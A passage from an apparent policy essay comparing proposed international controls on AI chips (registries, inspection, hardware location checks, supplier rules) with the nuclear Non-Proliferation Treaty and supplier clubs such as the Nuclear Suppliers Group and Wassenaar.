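1. Chip makers and sellers report every transfer to a registry, and each chip may get its own ID. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin.
2. Whoever holds a chip is responsible for it until the next holder takes over, and auditors make random checks.
3. New chips contain security hardware, which might confirm their location, limit how many can work together, or shut them down if nobody renews their permit.
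4. Members stop selling large quantities to states outside the agency.

He expects refusal to work because chips are hard to stockpile. Uranium keeps its value for decades, but a data centre full of old chips falls behind within a few years.

The agreement would improve on the NPT by letting excluded states gain access if they met the standards. Belfield admits that critics could still call the division unfair, and that the UAE or Saudi Arabia might resent limits on their imports. He replies that US export controls already affect the whole market and that his agreement would at least offer excluded states a way in. This reply is weaker now that the United States has dropped its worldwide licence requirement. Portugal and Mexico can now buy chips freely without adopting any AI regulation, so under the agreement they would take on new duties for access they already have. Malaysia, which now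 needs licences, would have more to gain.

### More generous terms, or a limit for everyone

Cullen O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, published a similar plan two months before Belfield wrote his. Members would regulate dangerous AI, share the benefits of safe AI, and keep high-risk systems from non-members. O'Keefe puts much more weight on sharing the benefits than Belfield does. The countries that gained most from AI would have to contribute to programmes for the others, especially those in the Global South. The recipients would help write the terms, and might choose subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, training or cash.

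O'Keefe also sees a problem that civilian nuclear aid shared, which is that a state could leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received. Access to a model running in another country's data centre would be safer because the host could cut it off, but for the same reason it would be worth less to the recipient. He wants benefits that strengthen recipients without helping them to defect, and leaves open how to design them.

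In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. The chips themselves would enforce the limit, and governments would add a global registry, production quotas and export controls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also combines limits on training with export controls. A state under such a limit would benefit mainly because its rivals had to obey it too.

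A limit for everyone would demand the most from the leading countries, but it would not necessarily let the others catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model of a pause and finds that the leader stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. The follower advances partly by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes.

### What inspectors would have to check

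Any of these agreements would need inspectors to find out where the chips are, how many there are, and what they are running. New chips are the easiest to track because few plants can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that finding existing chips in undeclared data centres would be the first task to become unmanageable if dangerous AI needed less computing power.

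The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it located the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the total. It looked only for large data centres and used public sources, so governments could probably do better. Small sites would still be hard to find, because satellites may miss data centres that use less than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s. The US remote-access rule applies once a data centre rents about 750 H100s to companies from embargoed countries. A centre just over that limit could be a thirteenth of the size that satellites can reliably detect, so officials have to rely on the questions exporters ask and the records operators keep.

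In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips by how close they are to being usable. He bases the ratings on his own reading of published research, so they may miss progress that companies or intelligence agencies have made in secret.

| Task | Possible now | Needs engineering work | Needs research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and count chips | Visits to data centres; analysis of trade data | A chip registry; timing signals to work out location | Location hardware that strongly resists tampering |
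| Learn what chips are running | Cloud companies' records; electricity use, as a rough guide | Software that recognises AI training even when operators try to hide it | Counters built into chips; mathematical proof of how a developer trained a model |
| Stop forbidden use | Export controls; cloud companies refusing customers | External limits on the size of clusters | Off-switches built into chips |

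Ansari also lists a system in which several governments would have to approve a large training run before the chips could start. He rates this as speculative.

Checking a chip's location by timing signals is the most advanced of the methods that still need work. Ansari cites an estimate that the necessary network of servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. In Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Bill Foster, a member of Congress, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could verify where its chips were, though they put nothing in writing. An industry association that includes Nvidia had called location-verification requirements untested and potentially unworkable. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia has since said some foreign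 cloud companies will have to use its location-tracking technology. In December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

It is much harder to tell what a chip is doing. Software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Ansari estimates that the tools a treaty most needs, including counters built into chips, would take six to eight years or more to develop and install widely. Visits are already possible, but they need many inspectors and do not allow continuous monitoring.

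Rivals may be able to sustain a pause for only a limited time. Gan finds that they can do so only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. As computing power grows, a side that cheats can catch up with the frontier where development paused sooner, which leaves the other side less time to respond. In Gan's example, cooperation is possible for about 19 months, or 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but they show why less expensive inspection could matter as much as political will.

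### Whether a supplier can promise access

A country that accepts inspection in exchange for chips needs to know that the chips will keep coming. American policy gives it little reason to expect this. When the Commerce Department dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, one of its officials promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" with "trusted foreign countries", according to the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025). Eighteen months later, BIS imposed licence requirements on five countries, including Singapore, a close partner.

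Even a licence does not guarantee delivery. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but none had shipped. Nvidia later stopped its H200 shipments to China. Congress is now considering a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips. A ban would make American refusals more predictable, but a country in Belfield's agreement would need to be able to rely on American supply.

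A treaty would be harder to change than a BIS rule, but the United States could still leave it, as members can leave the NPT. A reserve would be a further safeguard. The IAEA keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for members whose normal supply fails. Chips soon go out of date, which is why Belfield expects refusal to work, but this would also make a reserve of chips much less useful and access hard to guarantee.

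Off-switches would make this problem worse for the buyer, because a supplier could use them after a sale to change its terms as well as to enforce them. Ansari expects many states to reject off-switches, and notes that the IAEA cannot shut down a reactor remotely. Buyers would have more protection if several governments had to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

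### What the supplier gives up

Article VI calls on the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate an end to their advantage. Neither Belfield's plan nor O'Keefe's would require the United States to give up its lead, though both would require it to regulate its own AI companies. O'Keefe would also require it to share benefits, and he wants procedures to restrain powerful members from acting alone. Belfield also explores a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train the most advanced models together, which would probably extend the US lead.

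The United States has not yet accepted even the domestic part of this bargain. A 2023 executive order required companies to report large training runs, which Belfield counted among the first steps towards his plan. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to Lau and colleagues, a sponsor of a federal bill on frontier AI was still rewriting it in December 2026. If the United States proposed a Secure Chips Agreement now, it would be asking other countries to adopt national rules that it lacks.

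Some recent American terms require investment as well as restraint. The draft of early 2026 would have made the largest buyers invest in US data centres. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* calculates that the UAE's promise to spend as much in America as at home effectively doubled the price of its chips. An investment requirement has some advantages for the buyer, since it is easier to check than a safety standard and leaves less to an official's judgement. But it favours rich countries. Kenya, for example, could adopt the UAE's safety rules but could not match its investment.

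The two kinds of concession also affect other countries differently. If the UAE protects its models from theft, people in Indonesia are safer, whereas a new data centre in Texas does nothing for them. American advisers want safeguards in the Gulf partly to keep the United States ahead. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended security measures to ensure that the UAE and Saudi Arabia "do not overtake the United States' lead in AI compute". It also recommended giving other countries access to useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for advanced computing power of their own. O'Keefe offers similar access as compensation for accepting limits, but CNAS's version would also help to keep the recipients dependent.

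## Did the treaty keep the number of nuclear states low?

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and the newest, North Korea, first tested a bomb in 2006. Defenders of the NPT often credit the treaty for the lower number. Defense One's *What a Major Arms Control Treaty Teaches Us About the Iran Deal* (2015), for example, claimed that nearly 50 years of the treaty had proved that multilateral agreements can make the world safer.

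Kennedy's warning is an unreliable baseline, however. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, which gave him a reason to stress the danger, and a country that could build a bomb did not necessarily want one. To credit the treaty, its defenders need to show that some countries would have acquired nuclear weapons without it.

### Who built the bomb and who gave it up

Pretorius and Sauer (2022) conclude in *When is it legitimate to abandon the NPT?* that the treaty has helped to contain the number of nuclear-armed states but has not frozen it. They count Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea as new since 1967. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but it probably built its first ones around the treaty's cut-off date of January 1967. The other three followed after the treaty opened for signature. Pretorius and Sauer add that countries outside the treaty helped others to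 arm. Pakistan helped to spread weapons technology to North Korea, Iran and Libya, and Israel assisted apartheid South Africa's programme.

The number of nuclear weapons has changed differently from the number of states that own them. Geo News cites an estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that the nine nuclear states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, with 90 per cent of them in American and Russian hands. The other seven states had only about 1,200. The two largest arsenals have shrunk by more than two-thirds since 1995, if Malaysia's figure of 40,000 warheads for that year is right. But the United States and Russia agreed many of those cuts with each other, outside the NPT, and New START, their last treaty limiting the arsenals, expired in February 2026.

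Several countries also worked towards a bomb and stopped, including Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan and Libya. South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. It had six finished bombs when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and ordered their destruction. South Africa joined the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state in 1991, and de Klerk publicly disclosed the bombs in 1993.

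South Africa decided to disarm before it joined the treaty, so defenders of the NPT cannot simply count its disarmament as a success for the treaty. The Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, and the government wanted to escape its isolation. These circumstances explain the decision at least as well as the NPT does. But the treaty gave South Africa a status that other governments would accept and a recognised way to prove that it had disarmed, since IAEA inspectors could check its account.

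North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, argued with inspectors in the early 1990s over how much plutonium it had made, and announced its withdrawal in 2003. According to Pretorius and Sauer, it accused the United States of threatening it with nuclear war and the IAEA of bias, and assured the Security Council that it would not build nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. That is a fair claim about finished weapons, but North Korea separated some plutonium while it was a member, so membership did not stop it from preparing to make them.

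### Countries chose whether to join

Comparing members with non-members is an unreliable test of the treaty's effect, because governments choose whether to join, and those that never wanted nuclear weapons had the least to lose by promising not to build them. The comparison would heavily favour the treaty, since almost every country has joined and almost no member has built a bomb.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why this makes the comparison unreliable. One government may join happily because it has no interest in a bomb and wants help with nuclear power. Another may want a bomb but join under pressure from its allies, and inspections and the threat of punishment may then stop it from building one. A third may inherit membership from its predecessors and regret it, but be unable to leave without revealing its plans. The treaty restrains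 the second and third governments but makes no difference to the first. Outsiders cannot tell them apart, because a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it.

The data are also poor. Governments hide their weapons programmes, so researchers disagree about which existed and when they began. Few countries have built a bomb, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change a study's conclusion. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed 13 statistical studies. Six linked treaty membership to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

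Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for self-selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in a given year, accounting for its general readiness to make international commitments, and then matched members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. In the matched sample, the estimated probability that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

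This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty works. Its weakness is that a government's readiness to sign treaties is only a rough guide to whether it secretly wants a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a hidden influence would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS calls their answer the most credible so far but thinks the question may be "fundamentally unidentified", an econometric term for a question the available data cannot answer. Researchers cannot assign countries to the treaty at random or rerun history without it.

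Even a correct estimate of the treaty's effect would not show how membership restrains governments. According to CSIS, optimists stress that the treaty reduces uncertainty about what other countries are doing and gives governments more to lose by cheating. If they are right, inspections may matter more than the promise not to build weapons. But the treaty may do little more than define what counts as a violation if governments comply mainly because they fear American punishment.

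### Guarantees, sanctions and superpower collusion

A country under another's military protection has less need for its own bomb. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber tested this idea in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), using a statistical comparison and a study of South Korea. They found that countries with a guarantee from a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Selection is a problem here too, because the comparison would overstate the effect of guarantees if allies protected only countries they already trusted, and understate it if they protected those most tempted to arm.

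American sanctions have a poor record of stopping nuclear weapons programmes that have already begun. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argues that this is because the threat of sanctions deterred other countries from ever starting a programme. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made this threat credible. After that, a government that relied on American trade, aid or protection could expect to lose a great deal by seeking a bomb. Only governments with little to lose still tried, so the sanctions the United States actually imposed mostly fell on countries that could bear them.

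His statistical evidence covers countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, and he also examines South Korea and Taiwan. The statistical evidence fits his theory that countries dependent on the United States became less likely to seek the bomb once the threat was credible. Other explanations are harder to rule out, since countries that trade heavily with the United States often also have its protection.

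A study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative similarly found that the non-proliferation regime discouraged countries without a nuclear programme from seeking weapons, but that countries that already had one became less likely to give it up. Miller's argument suggests that this is because only the most determined governments start a programme when they know the penalties.

These causes are hard to separate in South Korea's case. It began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops. Washington threatened to cut off support for its civilian nuclear industry and to reconsider the alliance. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and soon afterwards gave up its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant, which could have supplied plutonium. The American security guarantee and the threat of losing it probably mattered more than the treaty.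 The treaty may still have helped by turning an American demand into an obligation that South Korea shared with its neighbours.

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use a mathematical model of bargaining to explain the regime as a deal between the United States and the Soviet Union to restrain their own allies. An ally resents being kept from nuclear weapons and may want something in return, so each superpower was more willing to restrain its allies if the other did the same. Moscow particularly wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. The two governments could agree on a draft treaty once Washington had dropped a plan to share control of a nuclear force with its European allies.

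The theory also explains some of the exceptions. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a South African nuclear test site, the Soviets told the United States, and pressure from both countries led South Africa to abandon the test. In the 1980s the United States needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, so it waived sanctions while Pakistan worked on a bomb. Neither case is decisive. South Africa went on to build bombs without testing them, and a model that fits past events does not show that the treaty would have failed without collusion. Sweden, for example, was neutral in the Cold War and had its own reasons for giving up its programme.

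The treaty could have helped even if these explanations are right, because the superpowers needed an agreed rule to enforce and learned from inspections when someone had broken it. But if the explanations are right, the treaty's text and its members' goodwill would have achieved much less without American alliances, American markets and Soviet cooperation.

### Three failed reviews

The treaty's review conferences in 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without an agreed document, which would be alarming if members had stayed because they thought the treaty was fair. In 2015 the United States blocked the document over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). In 2022 Russia objected to passages about its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

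Diplomats from 130 states met in New York for the 2026 conference, two months after the United States and Israel began a new war against Iran. On the first day, the United States objected at length when the Non-Aligned Movement nominated Iran as one of 35 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post. Over the next four weeks, negotiators steadily weakened the draft. Geo News reports that they removed a reference to Iran's "non-compliance", all mention of North Korea's programme, and a direct call on Washington and Moscow to negotiate a successor to New START.

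The final draft kept one sentence about Iran, which stated that it "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". This repeats what Article II requires of every non-nuclear-weapon state. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran refused to be singled out, and complained that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. On 22 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward. According to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Treaty Talks End Without Deal Amid US-Iran Dispute*, he said that no single state had blocked it, since there had been no consensus to block, but he called the sentence about Iran "a very important reason" for the failure.

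Goodman (2026) observes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue. He concludes that reviews cannot ignore such issues but should not focus on them. His observation also counts against reading the failures as a revolt by the non-nuclear states. A nuclear-weapon state blocked agreement in 2015 and 2022, and the United States was on one side of the main dispute in 2026.

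Unequal status was still part of the background. The promise of a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons had helped persuade members to make the treaty permanent in 1995. In 2026 Iran could complain that two nuclear-armed states, one of them outside the treaty, had attacked a non-nuclear-weapon state's inspected facilities.

A failed review conference does not change anyone's legal duties. Pretorius and Sauer note that more of these conferences have failed than succeeded, so the treaty has survived such failures before. Viet still called a third consecutive failure "disastrous for this regime". Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, told AP that rhetorical support for the treaty was strong but that its foundations were "cracking". Six months later, Khotcholava (2026) found in *The fault lines that persist six months on* that members were still divided over disarmament,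 non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

### Iran's threat to leave

Iranian members of parliament had proposed leaving the treaty before the conference. Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026) dates one bill to 28 March, when parliament was not meeting because of the war. The bill would also have repealed the law implementing the 2015 nuclear deal and endorsed nuclear energy cooperation with friendly countries. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* reports that Ebrahim Rezaei, a spokesman for parliament's national security committee, argued that the treaty had "brought us no benefit" because it had not protected Iran from attacks by nuclear powers. It also reports him saying that Iran still did not intend to build nuclear weapons.

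The pressure grew in September, when the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to comply with its safeguards obligations. Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* reports that 23 of the board's 35 members voted in favour, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. Members of parliament then submitted another bill to withdraw from the treaty. On 23 November the chairman of the national security committee, Ebrahim Azizi, was quoted as saying that parliament would urgently pass a law to leave the treaty once the country's leadership decided to do so (Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026)).

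Azizi's condition means that the bills do not commit Iran to anything. They let its leaders threaten to leave the treaty without facing the consequences of leaving. The September vote may be a more worrying sign for the treaty. If Coe and Vaynman are right that the treaty rests on agreement between the great powers, Russia and China's opposition to the referral suggests that this support is weakening. A single vote is limited evidence, though, since both countries still have their own reasons not to want more nuclear-armed neighbours.

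### Why members stay

Pretorius and Sauer cite research that counts 200 withdrawals from international organisations since 1945, and they note that a third of the organisations founded since 1815 no longer exist. By comparison, the Non-Proliferation Treaty has had one announced withdrawal in more than half a century, which is remarkable for a treaty that many of its members call unfair.

States have stayed in the treaty partly because most still want it to bind their neighbours, even if they resent the five nuclear-weapon states. Leaving would also invite suspicion, because since North Korea's exit other governments have tended to treat withdrawal as a sign that a state is about to acquire nuclear weapons. The United States has proposed penalties for withdrawal, including limits on nuclear supplies, the return of equipment a state has already bought, and Security Council sanctions.

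Discontented members also have other ways to protest. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between "exit", or leaving an organisation, and "voice", or complaining from within. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Pretorius and Sauer see this treaty as a mixture of exit and voice, because its supporters bypassed the NPT without leaving it.

These reasons suggest that the treaty could lose a lot of legitimacy in the social sense before it lost many members. A full membership list is therefore weak evidence that members think the arrangement is rightful, since some may stay because they approve of it and others because leaving would do them too much harm.

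### The argument for leaving

Pretorius and Sauer think non-nuclear states should consider leaving the treaty, though their argument applies mainly to those without a nuclear-armed ally. They judge withdrawal by whether it is legal, whether it is morally justified, and what it would express. Their legal case is good because Article X allows a state to withdraw. A state might also claim that the nuclear-weapon states had violated something essential to the treaty's purpose (a "material breach"), but those states would deny it.

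Pretorius and Sauer argue on moral grounds that staying in the treaty makes a state complicit. The five nuclear-weapon states use the treaty to justify weapons they have promised to negotiate away, and every remaining member helps them do so. A single state that left would look like North Korea, but a large group of states that accept inspections and have signed the ban treaty could leave together in protest at the lack of disarmament. They compare this to civil disobedience and expect it to shift the stigma onto the states with nuclear weapons.

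Critics reply that the departing states would give up their legal claim under Article VI, and that many exits could destroy the treaty and lead more countries to arm. Pretorius and Sauer answer that the claim has produced little. They expect most departing states to stay unarmed and to transfer their safeguards agreements to the ban treaty or another instrument. They concede that some states might acquire nuclear weapons afterwards, but would blame this on the NPT's declining legitimacy.

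Their answer is weakest on this last point. The danger comes from the few states that might want a bomb, so the good intentions of the majority are not enough. Pretorius and Sauer themselves say that a collective exit would make it easier for other states to withdraw, which would help a government that wanted to leave for the wrong reasons. Most safeguards agreements with the IAEA also last only as long as the state belongs to the NPT, so inspectors could lose their right to visit unless new agreements were ready in time.

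Pretorius and Sauer are more persuasive about bargaining. A threat to leave the treaty is one of the few forms of pressure that non-nuclear states kept after 1995, and it is useless if everyone knows they will never carry it out. But it would need many governments to act together, and they acknowledge that there is little official support for this.

### Which of these causes exist for AI chips

BIS's warning to governments that tolerate evasion shows that the United States can threaten sanctions over chips much as it did over nuclear weapons. Malaysia, which depends heavily on American trade, quickly promised to comply. Miller's findings suggest that such threats work best on countries that depend on the United States and have not yet started a programme. They would be much less effective against China, which depends less on the United States and already makes its own AI chips.

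Security guarantees do not carry over to chips as easily. An American promise to defend Japan can replace a Japanese bomb, because both are meant to deter an attack, but not the chips that a Japanese bank or hospital needs. The closest substitute would be reliable access to AI models running on someone else's chips, as O'Keefe proposes. South Korea's reaction to the American troop withdrawal suggests that a country that begins to doubt its supplier has more reason to develop its own technology, and the United States has changed its chip rules several times in two years.

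The superpowers have no agreement on chips. The Soviet Union helped to write the NPT and was one of the states it recognised as nuclear powers, whereas China is the main target of the chip rules. China therefore has no reason to enforce them, and its companies can gain by selling to the countries that the United States restricts. On Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, this makes it harder for the United States to restrain its friends, since each refusal risks driving them towards China. Villasenor's worry about lost customers is a commercial version of the same problem.

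There is also no norm against owning many AI chips. Governments compete to attract data centres and boast about them, whereas most would hide a nuclear weapons programme. A narrower norm, such as one against using AI to design pathogens, might win wide support, but it would not settle how many chips a country such as Brazil should have.

The best evidence on whether the treaty kept the number of nuclear states low would be the private records of governments that seriously considered a bomb but had neither an American security guarantee nor much American trade to lose. If those governments held back because of the treaty's inspections or their promise under it, agreed rules can restrain states even without a powerful enforcer, which would favour Belfield's plan for a chip agreement with inspections. If the only governments that held back had a guarantee or feared sanctions, the treaty mostly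 recorded restraint that had other causes. That would suggest that a chip agreement could bind states that depend on America but not its rivals, at least until the US and Chinese governments both wanted it.

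## Rules made by suppliers and rules agreed by treaty

Article III of the NPT forbids members to sell equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing fissile material unless safeguards apply, but it doesn't list the equipment. A supplier could have read those words narrowly and sold equipment that its competitors would not. The governments that sold nuclear equipment therefore agreed on the meaning without the buyers. With AI chips, the United States has gone further and written the rules alone. Writing a rule without the countries it restrains may be unfair, and it can also affect whether the rule works.

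### How a supplier club works

The members of a supplier club agree on a list of goods and the conditions for selling them. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a change, while buyers outside the club have no vote. Each government then puts the list into its own law and decides licence applications itself.

The first club of nuclear suppliers, later known as the Zangger Committee, began in 1971, when 15 states started meeting in Vienna under Claude Zangger of Switzerland. *Export Controls* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) reproduces its history. In 1974 the committee published a "trigger list" of items whose sale requires IAEA safeguards. A non-nuclear-weapon state outside the NPT could buy them only if it kept the material out of explosives, accepted safeguards, and did not resell to another such state without the same safeguards. These understandings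 have no status in international law. All 39 current members, including Russia and China, belong to the NPT.

India's 1974 nuclear test exposed a weakness in these arrangements, because India had made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes. In 1975 Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany met in London and founded what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Because the group was informal, it could include France, an important supplier that had not joined the NPT. The group published guidelines in 1978, but its members could not agree to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activity, so a country could still accept inspectors at an imported reactor while running an uninspected plant of its own.

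The group closed this gap in 1992. Since then, members have required a non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards on everything nuclear it has ("full-scope safeguards") before they will sell it items on the trigger list. The group also added a second list, of industrial goods with nuclear uses, after Iraq had bought uncontrolled goods and used them to make controlled ones. Members tell one another when they refuse to sell something on this second list. No member approves the same sale without first consulting the one that refused, which makes it harder for a buyer to play suppliers off against each other.

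Buyers had some part in the suppliers' rules. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's account, published by the IAEA as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), a committee of the 1990 NPT review conference had recommended full-scope safeguards, and the 1995 conference endorsed them. Many restricted states thus accepted, through the treaty, a condition that suppliers had adopted. The group also relies on the treaty for enforcement. It has no inspectors or formal secretariat, so it depends on the IAEA to check what buyers do, and the IAEA can do so because buyers have agreed to let it in.

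The Nuclear Suppliers Group says on its website that its guidelines do not discriminate, because they also apply to its 48 participants, most of which are major importers. That is a fair answer for most of the conditions, but full-scope safeguards are required only for sales to non-nuclear-weapon states, and only participants can block a new condition. The group admits new suppliers, including South Africa in 1995, Brazil in 1996 and Mexico in 2012. But the European Leadership Network (2023) points out that many capable exporters are still outside the group, and that each new member makes consensus harder to reach.

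### The exemption for India

India could not meet the 1992 condition without opening its weapons facilities to inspectors. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*, the United States pressed the group to exempt India, and some members were reluctant. The group began examining the question in 2005 and adopted the exemption by consensus in Vienna on 6 September 2008. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom complained that the United States had put "strong-arm pressure" on six governments that had openly opposed the exemption.

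In return, India separated its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and agreed to safeguards on the civilian ones. It also promised to follow the group's guidelines in its own exports, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, and work towards a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons. Members may sell only to the safeguarded civilian facilities, and they report approved sales to one another.

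The pragmatic case for the exemption is that India already had nuclear weapons, and three decades of refusing it technology had not persuaded it to give them up. The exemption at least put more of its reactors under inspection and committed a potential supplier to controlling its exports. Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, welcomed the end of a "technology denial regime" and took the decision as recognition of India's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials". Leaders in Washington, Paris, London and Moscow also called it historic, according to Srivastava (2008), in *NSG Waiver for India*, and American, French and Russian companies had reactors to sell.

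Opponents thought the Nuclear Suppliers Group was rewarding India for staying outside the NPT. Japanese campaigners, in Nuke Info Tokyo's *Japanese Groups Protest NSG Exemption for India*, warned that exempting a state that had built nuclear weapons outside the treaty could undermine it. Imported fuel might also let India use more of its own uranium for bombs.

WILPF went further and claimed that the exemption violated the NPT. This is doubtful, because Article III requires safeguards only on the material concerned, and the exemption keeps those. The opponents have a better argument from 1995, when the treaty's members declared that new buyers should accept full-scope safeguards and make a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, neither of which India did. The suppliers had benefited from the members' endorsement of their rule, then made an exception to it without consulting them.

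Rewarding a state that stayed outside the NPT is most dangerous if other states follow its example. Since the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rules in 2008, no state has left the treaty to seek the same terms, and Pakistan did not get them, so the exemption seems to have harmed the treaty's fairness more than its membership. It may also have made suppliers less strict about following the group's rules. China later sold Pakistan more reactors, claiming they were covered by an agreement from before it joined the group in 2004. Other members objected but could not stop the sale, because each government issues its own licences.

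India also wants to join the group, which would give it a say in the guidelines. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) explains that members have turned down India and Pakistan because neither belongs to the NPT. The group's criteria are a little more flexible. They treat treaty membership as a factor to consider and also accept regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons. France and Brazil took part before they joined the NPT, but France was a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty and Brazil belonged to the Latin American ban, while India has no comparable status or commitment.

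China is the main opponent of India's entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, according to GKToday's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, an Indian reference page. India was still collecting endorsements in June 2026, when Slovakia reaffirmed a "constructive approach" to its membership, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. Because the group decides by consensus, Washington had to persuade every other member in 2008, and a single member can now keep India out. If India joined, it could use the same rule to keep Pakistan out.

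### From CoCom to Wassenaar

The closest Cold War precedent for the chip controls was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which was unconnected to the NPT. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949, without a founding treaty, to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc, and later from China. By the end, its 17 members were Japan, Australia and all of NATO except Iceland. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a target country had to ask the others for an exception, and any one of them could block the sale.

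CoCom needed the consent of its members but not of the countries it targeted, which never gave it. The members' consent was not entirely free, because a US law of 1951 threatened to cut off aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Some companies still evaded the controls. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with machine tools and controllers that could make quieter submarine propellers, and disguised them in their licence applications. CoCom had no power to punish the companies, but the US Congress imposed trade sanctions on both.

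CoCom closed in 1994, when its members no longer agreed that Russia was an enemy. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with Russia as a founding member, and covers conventional arms and goods with both civil and military uses. Members agree on control lists and share information about sales they have refused. Each member still decides for itself what to sell, so one can approve a sale that another has refused. China is not a member, which may be one reason India was able to join in 2017 while its bid for the Nuclear Suppliers Group was stalled.

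Changes to the Wassenaar lists need consensus, and Russia is still a member. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the other members have had trouble updating the lists to cover new technology. In 2024 the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and several European countries got around this by adopting similar national controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. BIS then waived some of its licence requirements for countries that had adopted such controls.

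A group of suppliers can therefore restrict exports without the consent of the states it targets, but its members must agree on the danger. The Soviet Union was CoCom's main target, but it also helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where it shared the American interest in keeping other states from getting nuclear weapons. The United States and China do not share an interest in limiting who gets AI chips.

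### American law and foreign factories

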